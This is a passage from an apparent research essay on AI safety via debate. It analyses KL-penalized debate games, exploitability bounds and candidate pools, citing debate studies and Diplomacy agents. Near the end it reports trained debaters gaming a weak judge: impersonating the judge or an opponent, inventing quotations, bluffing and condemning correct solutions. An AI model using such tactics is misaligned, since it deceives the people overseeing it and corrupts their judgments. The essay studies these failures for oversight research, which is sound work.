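u(x_τ, y) ≥ v − τ [ KL(x*‖p) − KL(x_τ‖p) ] − τ [ KL(y‖q) − KL(y_τ‖q) ].

The last bracket is the extra loss from penalizing the critic. During training, the proposer faces a critic that stays near q, so it may never learn to answer an opponent that is far from q. The guarantee holds only for critics within a limited divergence of q. If that limit is D nats, the extra loss is at most τD.

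The players don't need the same penalty strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives each player its own strength and anchor policy, and proves that the players' average policies converge to an equilibrium of the penalized game. The guarantee multiplies each bracket by that player's strength. With strengths of 0.01 for the proposer and 0.001 for the critic, a critic that states the 50-digit factor adds at most 0.115 to the proposer's loss. With 0.01 for both, the limit would be too large to be useful.

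### Why the divergence need not grow with length

If the honest policy had to produce one particular text, its divergence would equal the negative log-probability of that text under the reference policy. At the earlier estimate of 2.25 nats per token, a fixed 1,000-token argument would give a divergence of 2,250 nats, which is a payoff penalty of 22.5 at τ = 0.01.

But an honest debater doesn't need a particular wording. Let E be the set of texts that count as adequate honest arguments on a question, and let ρ be the total probability that the reference gives them. Let x* be the reference conditioned on E, the policy that attains Müller and Cayci's minimum. It makes every text in E 1/ρ times as likely as the reference does, which gives

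KL(x*‖p) = ln(1/ρ).

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. Within E, the conditioned policy has the same relative probabilities as the reference, so its divergence comes only from restricting samples to E. If one reference sample in 1,000 is an adequate honest argument, the divergence is 6.9 nats. At τ = 0.01, the proposer's guaranteed payoff then falls by at most 0.07, whether the argument has 100 tokens or 10,000.

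Length can still matter indirectly, because longer arguments may have more places to go wrong. Suppose an argument needs 30 steps and the reference gets each one right 80% of the time. Then ρ is about 1 in 800 and the divergence is 6.7 nats. With 300 such steps, the divergence would be 67 nats and the possible loss 0.67. The divergence grows with the number of uncertain decisions the argument depends on.

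### The same replacement in PAC-Bayes bounds

The PAC-Bayes bounds from deep learning make the same replacement. In a standard form for classifiers, P is a prior over classifiers, Q is the distribution that training produces, and n is the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n ).

If P is uniform over M classifiers and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln M, the same logarithm as in the earlier bound. If Q is P restricted to a set of good classifiers with total probability ρ under P, the divergence is ln(1/ρ).

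Akinwande and colleagues could base their bound on the probability of a single text because their prompts were short. Any single long argument is too improbable for this to work, so debate needs a bound based on the probability of a set of texts.

In PAC-Bayes, the bound gets worse as the trained distribution moves further from the prior. In the debate guarantee, the trained proposer's divergence improves the bound, but the bound gets worse with the divergence of x*, which no one has to train.

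The PAC-Bayes formula also requires a prior that doesn't depend on the training examples, because its probability statement fails otherwise. The debate guarantee has no such requirement because it is an inequality about a fixed game, so developers can first fine-tune the reference on honest debates. If this raised ρ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the possible loss at τ = 0.01 would fall from 0.069 to 0.023.

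This fine-tuning may damage the model's earlier abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, did more of this damage than reinforcement learning when both reached the same performance on the new task. A reference that argues honestly more often but reasons less well could have a smaller ρ on hard questions.

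### What developers would have to know

The conditioned policy must be close to optimal, because if it guarantees only v − κ, the possible loss becomes κ + τ ln(1/ρ), minus the part that the trained proposer's own divergence offsets. The guarantee holds for every comparison policy, so the developers can choose the set E that gives the best bound. A stricter standard for E lowers κ but makes the texts that meet it rarer, as these invented figures show for τ = 0.01.

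| Standard for the set E | Share of reference texts | κ | τ ln(1/ρ) | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly right | 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.123 |
| Sound and clear | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Beyond criticism | 1 in a billion | 0 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

To belong in E, a text must be honest and also do well with the judge against the strongest reply. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to assess a fixed set of solutions, giving it access to the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Arguments that are both true and convincing may therefore be much rarer than true ones.

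In a debate with several turns, the divergence adds up across the proposer's texts. If the proposer writes three texts and an adequate one has probability 1 in 1,000 each time, the total is 20.7 nats and the possible loss is 0.21. The critic can raise this total with a confusing attack that makes honest replies rare under the reference, because the proposer then has to diverge further from the reference to stay honest. For the one-sided guarantee, ρ must therefore be a lower limit that holds after anything the critic might write, not an average over typical debates.

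Developers also have to estimate ρ, by sampling texts from the reference and deciding which are adequate. The divergence depends on the logarithm of ρ, so the estimate can be rough. If one of 1,000 samples is adequate, we can be 95% confident that ρ is at least 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The divergence is then at most 9.9 nats, compared with a point estimate of 6.9, and the possible loss rises only from 0.07 to 0.10. With ten adequate texts in 10,000 samples, the upper limit on the divergence is 7.5 nats. If none are adequate, there is no upper limit, however many samples there are.

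Each question needs its own estimate of the divergence. Suppose the reference policy produces an adequate argument half the time on easy questions and one time in a billion on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average share of adequate arguments is 25%, which suggests a divergence of 1.4 nats. But the average of the per-question divergences is 10.7 nats, nearly all of it from the hard questions.

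Published accuracies therefore give only a lower limit on the average divergence. Kenton and colleagues' policy initially answered slightly under two thirds of its mathematics questions correctly. If honesty required only a correct final answer, the average divergence would be at least 0.4 nats, but it could be far higher if the failures came from questions the policy almost never solves. A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning, so the share of sound arguments is probably smaller.

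### How far an opponent can move

The two-sided guarantee is useful only if we know which opponents fit within a given budget. One common way to make a stronger player without more training is best-of-N selection, which samples N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that its divergence from the policy it samples from is at most

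ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Many earlier papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model produces a good and a bad output with equal probability. For any N, selection can at most make the good output certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, which is ln(1/ρ) with ρ = 1/2. The formula, however, grows without limit as N increases. It is nearly exact when every text has a different score and the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice in N samples, as is common for long texts.

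The table gives the largest extra loss that each kind of critic could cause at τ = 0.01, before subtracting the trained critic's own divergence.

| Critic | Divergence from its reference | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | at most 1.4 nats | 0.014 |
| Best of 50 | at most 2.9 nats | 0.029 |
| Best of 1,000 | at most 5.9 nats | 0.059 |
| Best of a million | at most 12.8 nats | 0.128 |
| Always gives a reply found once in a billion samples | 20.7 nats | 0.207 |
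| States the 50-digit factor | about 115 nats | no useful limit |

These critics select from the reference q. An opponent might instead sample from the trained critic, y_τ, which already attacks the proposer well. The two-sided guarantee gives no useful bound for that policy, because the policy's divergence from q includes whatever it gains. But selecting from N samples can make any text at most N times as likely, so it raises the critic's average payoff at most N-fold. If the trained critic wins 0.1% of debates, the best of 50 samples wins at most 5%.

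The budget also counts differences in style. If an outside model's style adds 0.2 nats per token to its divergence from q, style alone adds 200 nats over 1,000 tokens, even if the model's arguments are ordinary. If style doesn't affect the verdict, we can apply the guarantee to a critic that makes the same arguments in the reference's style, because it earns the same payoff. If style does affect the verdict, the outside model's divergence exceeds any useful budget.

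### How far trained models have moved

Few of the available measurements give a total in nats. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to write factually accurate long answers. The model's divergence from the base model levelled off at about 0.005 while its responses grew from about 100 to 700 tokens. If this figure is an average per token, as is common in training logs, the total is about 3.5 nats for a 700-token response, roughly half the divergence needed for a one-in-1,000 honest argument.

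*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares a policy trained within a budget of Δ nats with best-of-n selection at n = exp(Δ). By that conversion, 3.5 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 33 samples.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measures the divergence at each token on mathematics problems, for up to 4,096 tokens, by giving the trained model and its base model the same preceding text. The divergence was largest at the start of the response and then fell sharply, which fits the idea that training mostly changes a few early decisions about how to approach a problem. Small differences later in the response can still add up, since an average of 0.001 nats per token over 4,000 tokens would add another 4 nats.

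The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba found a similar concentration in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, made almost the same next-token predictions as the base model at more than 83% of positions. The version trained with SimpleRL, which has tighter constraints, did so at more than 98%. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with a trained version's choices was enough to recover the gain in accuracy.

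These percentages don't give the total KL divergence that the guarantee needs. The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2 at any position, while KL divergence has no such limit. Large changes also appeared throughout individual responses. If 17% of positions changed by an average of 0.1 KL nats each, a 1,000-token text would have a divergence of 17 nats, and the total would grow with length.

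Shenfeld and colleagues offer a reason to expect the total divergence to be small. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, so it mostly reweights answers the model could already give. In a simplified setting, they prove that it converges to the solution closest to the original model in KL divergence, even without a penalty. For a task that a text either passes or fails, the closest policy that always passes is the reference conditioned on passing. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the reference's probability of passing. In their experiments, language models trained with a pass-or-fail reward and no explicit penalty moved less than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

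The direction of the divergence matters when comparing numbers across these papers. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which also found smaller changes from reinforcement learning, report KL(p‖x), an average over texts from the original model, while the guarantee uses KL(x‖p). For best-of-50 selection, the general upper limits are 45 nats for KL(p‖x) and 2.9 nats for KL(x‖p). For the conditioned honest policy, KL(p‖x) is infinite because the policy never writes the reference's inadequate texts.

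None of these runs trained debaters. Kenton and colleagues did, but with a proprietary algorithm. The figures make a divergence of a few nats plausible for a debater that starts from a capable model, but an opponent rewarded for finding weaknesses might move the proposer much further.

### Objections and replies

**The honest policy is unknown.** Debate is meant for questions on which people can't reliably recognize a good argument, and no one can estimate ρ on those questions. The guarantee holds whether or not anyone knows x*, but calculating its size requires knowing x*. Developers could measure ρ on questions with checkable answers and see how it falls as the questions get harder. The loss grows slowly, from 0.02 when ρ is 1 in 10 to 0.14 when it is 1 in a million, so a rough extrapolation may be good enough until honest arguments become extremely rare.

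Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) shows how the choice of test questions can hide that case. Its debates used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on programming, abstract puzzles and formal proofs. One comparison used 30 questions drawn at random from those on which the model had succeeded at least once, but not always, in 50 attempts. Even one success in 50 suggests a divergence of only 3.9 nats, so the divergence looks small enough on every question in that sample. The sample excluded questions on which the model never succeeded, and for those the divergence has no known upper limit.

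**There may be several equilibria.** This doesn't weaken the payoff guarantee, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value and every equilibrium policy for the proposer guarantees it. But it matters for honesty. In the one-sided game, the trained proposer can't guarantee more than v, so the guarantee implies

KL(x_τ‖p) ≤ KL(x*‖p)

for every optimal policy x*. As τ shrinks, the proposer therefore approaches the optimal policy closest to the reference. If an honest and a misleading argument both guarantee v, and the reference misleads 99% of the time, the trained proposer will also mislead 99% of the time and lose nothing.

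**Honest play may not be an equilibrium.** In that case, the proof still works if we replace v with the payoff that honest play guarantees. If honesty guarantees 0.4 in a game with a value of 0.6, a proposer with ρ = 1/1,000 and τ = 0.01 is guaranteed at least 0.33. However, it might get that payoff by lying, since lying has a higher payoff in this game.

The inequality above can sometimes reveal this problem. If the conditioned honest policy is within κ of optimal, the trained proposer can't be more than ln(1/ρ) + κ/τ nats from its reference at the one-sided equilibrium. Suppose ln(1/ρ) is 6.9 for some question, τ is 0.01, and the developers believe κ is 0.05. The limit is then 11.9 nats. If the proposer has moved 20 nats, either training hasn't converged or honest arguments do worse with this judge than the developers believe. A divergence below the limit doesn't rule out the problem, because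 a dishonest policy can also stay close to the reference.

**Persuasive tricks can diverge as little from the reference as honest arguments do.** Always using a misleading style that appears in one reference text in 1,000 also gives a divergence of 6.9 nats. Against a fixed critic, a trick with reference probability σ becomes more common than honest argument when its payoff is higher by more than τ ln(ρ/σ). If honest arguments make up a tenth of the reference's texts and the trick one in 1,000, an advantage of 0.05 is enough at τ = 0.01. A language model's support includes many ways to mislead, although *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* describes the penalty as keeping an agent within the "safe" support of its reference.

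Arcadia Alignment's experiments show that a small divergence can raise or lower accuracy. Choosing the best of 10 solutions, at a divergence of no more than 1.4 nats, raised accuracy by 20 to 40% in some settings. In others, the same amount of selection raised the proposer's win rate while its accuracy fell. On the programming questions, this happened when the judge saw only the solution. Adding a critic removed the effect, because the critic's reply changed what the judge rewarded. At τ = 0.01, the penalty for 1.4 nats is 0.014, too small to have prevented the fall in accuracy.

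## Restricting the answers and arguments

Developers can also give the players fewer options. The worst-case bound then depends on the logarithm of the smaller number, but it covers only the options that remain.

### Fixed answer choices

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two debaters argue about a short story that the judge can't read, except for the passages the debaters quote. The questions come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading dataset, and each debate is between the correct answer and one wrong answer.

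When debaters choose between two answers, the logarithm of the number of options is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the choice adds only 0.007 to the bound at τ = 0.01. But the debaters still argue in free text, so the logarithm for the arguments is as large as before. If the experimenters assign the answers, the debaters choose only their arguments.

The small figure is valid for the answer stage only if we treat the payoff that follows each answer as fixed. Suppose the proposer picks an answer and then argues for it. With the arguments the trained models write, the right answer earns 0.4 and the wrong one earns 0.5, so the proposer almost always picks the wrong answer. It loses almost nothing by this given those arguments, but the best honest argument for the right answer would earn 0.8, which is 0.3 more.

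Someone also has to write the list of fixed choices. If no one can answer the question yet, the list may omit the correct answer, and even good debating cannot add it.

Restricting the arguments to pieces of evidence helps much more. A debater who could only quote one passage of up to 100 words from a 5,000-word story would have about 500,000 options, or 13 nats. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the players together revealed six pixels of a 28-by-28 image. Each pixel contributes at most ln 784 = 6.7 nats, so the six contribute at most 40 nats, and the bound is 0.40 at τ = 0.01.

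*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returns to this kind of debate, with players that show the judge small sections of an image. It varies how hard the players optimize by using quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of the options. If that share is 1%, the divergence from a random choice is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, however many sections the image has. The players in these games can't explain their evidence, so the judge has to work out what it means. This is a serious limitation when the debate is about a proof or a long program.

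### Length limits

A limit of 150 words allows about 200 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 2,350 nats per player, so the bound at τ = 0.01 is 23.5 for one player and 47 for both. This is five times smaller than in the standard example, but the bound would have to be nearly 50 times smaller still to be informative.

Ruling out gibberish as well doesn't make the bound useful. At the earlier estimate of 2.25 nats per token, there are at most about e⁴⁵⁰ readable texts of 200 tokens. A uniform reference over those texts would give a bound of 9, and the bound would fall below 1 only for texts of 22 tokens or fewer. Splitting a debate into many short statements doesn't help either, because only the total number of tokens matters.

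Word limits can still help, for instance by stopping a critic from winning by length alone, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. But they can also exclude the honest argument. A 200-token limit leaves room for a confident false claim but not for a sound argument that needs 30 steps of 20 tokens each.

### Candidate pools: the Arcadia Alignment study

A third way to shrink the game is to sample a few texts from a model and let the players choose only among those. The bound then depends on the logarithm of the number of samples, however long the texts are.

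Arcadia Alignment built such a game for each of 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles on coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (formal proofs). For each question, the debater model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge model then gave a one-word verdict on whether the solution was correct, and the payoff was the judge's probability of "yes" relative to "no".

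The main results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. Further runs used GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges. One question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500, while the judging cost about $3.

The team then optimized the players without training them, working backwards from the end of the debate. In the version with one critique, each solution's value is its average payoff against a critic who draws m of the 50 critiques, with replacement, and uses the most damaging. The proposer draws n of the 50 solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. If r is a solution's rank, counted from the worst, the probability of choosing it is

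(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 10, the proposer picks the best solution in the pool 18% of the time. Debaters also select from several candidates in the earlier paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but as a shortcut, the judge scores the candidates with a placeholder in place of one player's turn.

The team measured how often the chosen solution was correct. When the judge saw only the solution, going from one sample to the best of 20 raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Critiques helped on the formal proofs and the programming questions, even when no one selected the strongest critiques. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. It lowered accuracy on the proofs, where the proposer won more often but was right less often.

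Some of these gains could have come from the extra text alone. To check this, the team gave the proposer a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal together. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs.

### The null result on optimizing the critic

Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain in accuracy from optimizing the critic. The proposer did about as well when it selected solutions against unselected critiques as when it selected them against the worst of ten critiques.

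This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it sounds. A critic choosing the best of ten finds the strongest critique in its pool only 18% of the time, so the optimization was mild. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques, which left the confidence intervals too wide to rule out a small benefit. The critics also wrote without hidden reasoning, to save money, and often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them by that point.

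A follow-up to the study finds that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect on accuracy, while selecting the most damaging critique had little effect, except on the programming questions with rebuttals. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also traces most of the benefit of debate at test time to the critic's first message, and finds that removing the rebuttal rounds changed the judge's performance very little.

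None of this measures exploitability. Accuracy can stay the same while a stronger critic takes a large share of the payoff, because the proposer may have no better solution to switch to.

### What the bound gives for a pool

Arcadia Alignment did not add a KL penalty or compute a bound, and best-of-N selection doesn't produce a regularized equilibrium. But we can apply the worst-case bound to the same tree of texts. Suppose each player's reference is uniform over the samples available at its turn. The proposer chooses among 50 solutions and later among 20 rebuttals, and the critic chooses among 50 critiques:

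ln 50 + ln 20 + ln 50 = 10.8 nats.

At τ = 0.01, total exploitability within the tree is therefore at most 0.108. Adding the two players' separate limits, which turn-taking makes larger, gives a looser bound of 0.22. Both bounds are far below 1, and neither depends on how long the texts are.

Smaller pools give even smaller bounds. Elasky and Nakasako ran debates in which each debater generated four candidate speeches and used the highest-scoring one. If each debater gives two speeches, the total is 4 ln 4 = 5.5 nats, and the bound would be 0.055.

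### What the pool leaves out

An outside opponent doesn't have to choose from the pool. Let gap₀ be exploitability when the players may deviate only to texts in the pool. Let ω_x be how much more the proposer could earn against y with the best text of any kind than with the best text in the pool, and let ω_y be the critic's equivalent. The definition of exploitability then gives

gap(x, y) = gap₀(x, y) + ω_x + ω_y.

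The worst-case bound limits only the first term. The two omission errors, ω_x and ω_y, can add up to almost 1, and neither τ nor the size of the pool limits them.

We can calculate which texts a pool is likely to miss. If a share s of the model's samples contain a given kind of attack, a pool of N samples includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. For N = 50, this probability reaches 95% only if s is at least 5.8%. The table gives the same threshold for other pool sizes.

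| Samples in the pool | Logarithm | Addition to the bound at τ = 0.01 | Share needed for a 95% chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.014 | 53% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.030 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.039 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.069 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.138 | 0.0003% |

Increasing the pool from 50 samples to a million adds only 0.1 to the bound and catches attacks that are about 20,000 times rarer. The main obstacle is the price of sampling. At the study's cost per call, 1,000 samples at each of the three stages would cost about $9.5 million per question.

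Small pools can also miss the honest argument. If one sample in 1,000 is an adequate honest argument, a pool of 50 contains one only 4.9% of the time. On the same question, the guarantee based on the honest policy's divergence would limit the loss to 0.07, because a penalized proposer can still produce texts that a small pool would miss. Arcadia Alignment largely avoided this problem on the proposer's side by choosing questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but at most 60% of eight attempts, which means at least one success in eight. At that rate, a pool of 50 almost certainly contains a correct solution.

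Optimizing the critic was less safe. On the programming questions, the most effective critiques gave an input on which the solution failed. On five of the ten questions, optimizing the critic helped because some critiques in the pool contained such a counterexample. On another question, even the strongest critique had no working counterexample, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

One of the successful critiques shows how little the judge checked. The task was to find how long a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. For a centre with two neighbours, the solution's formula gives 6. According to the critique, the correct answer was 4, and the judge's score for the solution dropped to 0.0, compared with 0.59 after a weaker critique. The walk takes 5 steps on average, so the solution and the critique are both wrong. Because a wrong critique can win, a pool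 that contains a winning attack may not contain a sound one.

### When a small pool is enough

Sampled pools have guarantees against opponents who also sample. For a fixed solution, we can be 95% confident that at most 5.8% of new critiques from the same model would do more damage than the worst of the 50 in the pool. *Hide-and-Seek with Directional Sensing* (2011) develops this idea for zero-sum games in which both players sample their options and solve the resulting small game. It bounds how many samples a player needs for its policy to be secure with a chosen level of confidence. These guarantees don't cover an opponent who searches for an omitted text instead of sampling one.

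A small pool can be good enough even against that opponent if the texts come from the right distribution. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) proves a lemma about replacing a policy x with an even mixture of k texts sampled from it. For a game in which each player writes one text, with payoffs from 0 to 1, the lemma says that the mixture's payoff is within ε of x's payoff against every critic, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

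k ≥ ln(2|B|/δ) / (2ε²).

In the standard example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 588,000 of the roughly 10^5,107 available texts, and the guarantee covers every possible reply. It still depends on the logarithm of the number of the critic's options, but more samples can offset that term.

The samples must come from a policy that already plays well. The mixture guarantees at least v − 0.1 if x is an optimal policy, but only the reference's own guarantee minus 0.1 if x is the reference. Finding good texts is hard, but once someone has found them, the pool's small size is harmless.

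### Candidate sets in Diplomacy

Researchers have tested candidate pools most thoroughly in Diplomacy, a board game in which up to seven players fight for control of Europe. On each turn, all players secretly write orders for all their units at the same time, so one action is a combination of orders. The "no-press" version forbids the players to talk. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible actions per turn at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴, which gives a natural logarithm of 48 to 147 nats. Even the upper figure is less than the logarithm for 13 tokens of free text.

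Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to choose the orders one unit at a time, which turns one large choice into a series of small ones. This makes learning easier but leaves the bound unchanged. They prove that the unit-by-unit policy gives the same distribution as the original policy, and their guarantee for two-player games is again a worst-case bound over whole actions. Similarly, writing a text token by token does not change a debate bound.

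Other Diplomacy agents cut the number of actions. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) samples candidate actions and looks for the best response among them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. DORA samples 250 actions from a neural network, keeps the 50 most likely and solves the game restricted to those, which reduces the logarithm of the number of actions to 3.9 nats.

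They also give an example of what such a pool can miss. In one position, France is doing well unless Austria finds one of two actions that dislodge a French unit. A random legal action has about a one in a million chance of being one of those two, so a pool of 50 random actions has about a one in 20,000 chance of including one. Keeping only the 50 most likely of 250 samples makes it easier to miss an action to which the network assigns a low probability, because the selection can discard the action after it has been sampled.

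To find such actions, DORA uses a version of the double oracle method. The exact method solves the game restricted to the pool, finds each player's best response among all possible actions, adds those responses to the pool and repeats. If neither player has a response outside the pool that beats the ones inside, both omission errors are zero. DORA can't search 10²⁰ actions, so during training it generates up to 1,000 variations of actions already in the pool by changing the orders of units near a randomly chosen place on the map. It adds the best variation if the gain is large enough.

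This search made a large difference to the agents' Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. Agents trained without it reached 927. Adding random legal actions to the search raised the rating to 956, and adding local variations raised it to 1,023. In a two-player version of the game, the final agent beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78%.

But DORA was easy to exploit. Bakhtin and colleagues held it fixed and trained a second agent only to beat it, and this exploiter won 90.5% of its games. If the exploiter played both countries equally often, DORA's exploitability was at least 0.81 on the scale from 0 to 1. Letting DORA search for extra actions during play reduced the exploiter's win rate only to 85.8%.

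Missing actions explain only part of this. DORA also relies on a network that estimates how good each position is. An exploiter that proposed the same actions as DORA but learned better estimates won 65.7% of its games. The rest of the advantage from exploiting DORA depended on learning which actions to propose. Estimation errors may matter less in a debate, where the judge's verdict gives the payoff directly. Missing actions would probably be a bigger problem, since there are far more possible texts than Diplomacy moves.

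*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) later combined candidate sets with a KL penalty towards a model of human play. Two versions of the resulting agent ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. The paper's regret bound contains the logarithm of the number of actions, which is small when the game is solved over a small set. But the regret is measured against the actions in that set, with the penalties included. The people in the tournament were also not trained to exploit the agent.

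### Candidate sets in the consensus game

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of candidate answers to get better answers from a language model. A generator receives an instruction to answer correctly or incorrectly and picks an answer from the set. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players win if the guess is right, so they cooperate, unlike debaters. Each player has a KL penalty, with a strength of 0.1, for moving away from its initial policy, which comes from the language model.

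For multiple-choice questions, the set is the list of options, usually four. For open questions, the model samples 10 or 20 answers. The logarithm of the number of answers is therefore between 1.4 and 3.0 nats, and solving the game takes a fraction of a second once the model has scored the answers.

The results were best where the set was sure to contain the right answer. On the harder half of a multiple-choice science test, the method raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 47.3% to 58.7%. On grade-school mathematics, where the candidates were 20 sampled solutions, it scored 15.1%, compared with 14.7% for a simple majority vote. The gain may have been small because reweighting can't help when all 20 solutions are wrong. The sampling also excluded unlikely tokens, so some answers could never enter the set, however many samples the model produced.

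The game also has bad equilibria, even with very few options. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a question about Barack Obama's birthplace. If the generator outputs "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect, and the discriminator interprets the answers accordingly, both always win. Only the penalty favours the true convention, and only if the language model already favours it.

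### Adding best responses to a debate pool

Developers could apply the double oracle method to debate by training or prompting a model to beat the current players, adding the winning texts to the pool and solving the game again. The bound would grow slowly, since adding 1,000 attacks to a pool of 50 raises the logarithm of the pool's size from 3.9 to 7.0 nats.

Restricting arguments to a small pool would also keep the regularization penalty from deterring the critic from stating a 50-digit factor. In a pool of 51 texts with a uniform reference, the penalty for stating the factor is at most 0.039 at τ = 0.01 instead of 1.15, so the critic would state it, though someone would still have to find the factor first.

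The same change makes the judge's mistakes easier to exploit, because once a strange passage that fools the judge is in the pool, the proposer is penalized no more for using it than for using any other text. Ordinary sampling is unlikely to add such a passage, so it provides the protection that the penalty did before. A search for best responses removes that protection because it selects whatever wins. Developers would then have to check that each text they add is sound, which may be feasible for a factor or a failing input but not for a subtle argument on a question they can't answer themselves.

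They also wouldn't know when to stop, because the exact method ends when no text outside the pool does better, and no one can search all texts. If a search finds an attack that gains 0.2 more than anything in the pool, the omission error is at least 0.2. If it finds nothing, the error could still be large. DORA's results suggest this, since that agent had already searched for better actions throughout its training.

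## What trained debaters show, and how exploitability can be measured

Two groups trained language models to debate in 2026. In both studies the critic learned to exploit the judge, and neither a KL penalty nor a tight bound on exploitability would necessarily have prevented this. Neither group measured exploitability, but researchers have done so in other games by training a new opponent against a frozen player, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with DORA.

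### Accuracy with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. In these debates, they used the reference answers only to measure accuracy.

For comparison, the team also trained a proposer without a critic, and another that earned its reward directly from correct final answers.

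| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers, but this was a gain of only two percentage points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. This estimate is overconfident, as they acknowledge, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

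The difference after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training and need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue for too long. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

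The critic apparently had to train alongside the proposer for debate to help. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the judge alone. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimizing the critic added little, but picking the worst of ten critiques is much weaker optimization than reinforcement learning. A frozen critic also can't adapt once the proposer learns to get past it.

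Kenton and colleagues don't state a KL penalty or coefficient for their proprietary algorithm, so we can't calculate any of the earlier bounds for these debaters.

### How the critics won

Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without word limits, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words.

Within these limits, the critic often pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which convinced the judge. It also objected to supposed ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. At 150 words it used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

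Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Training had this effect whether the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against them, because it earned its reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

Debaters behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply raised the weaker judge's accuracy to nearly that of the standard judge without a reply, even though the proposer also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

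Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and co-authors, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters with a Llama 3.1 8B judge and a limit of 768 tokens per turn. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. Kenton and colleagues point out that the untrained model could already solve most of these easier problems, which left debate less room to improve accuracy.

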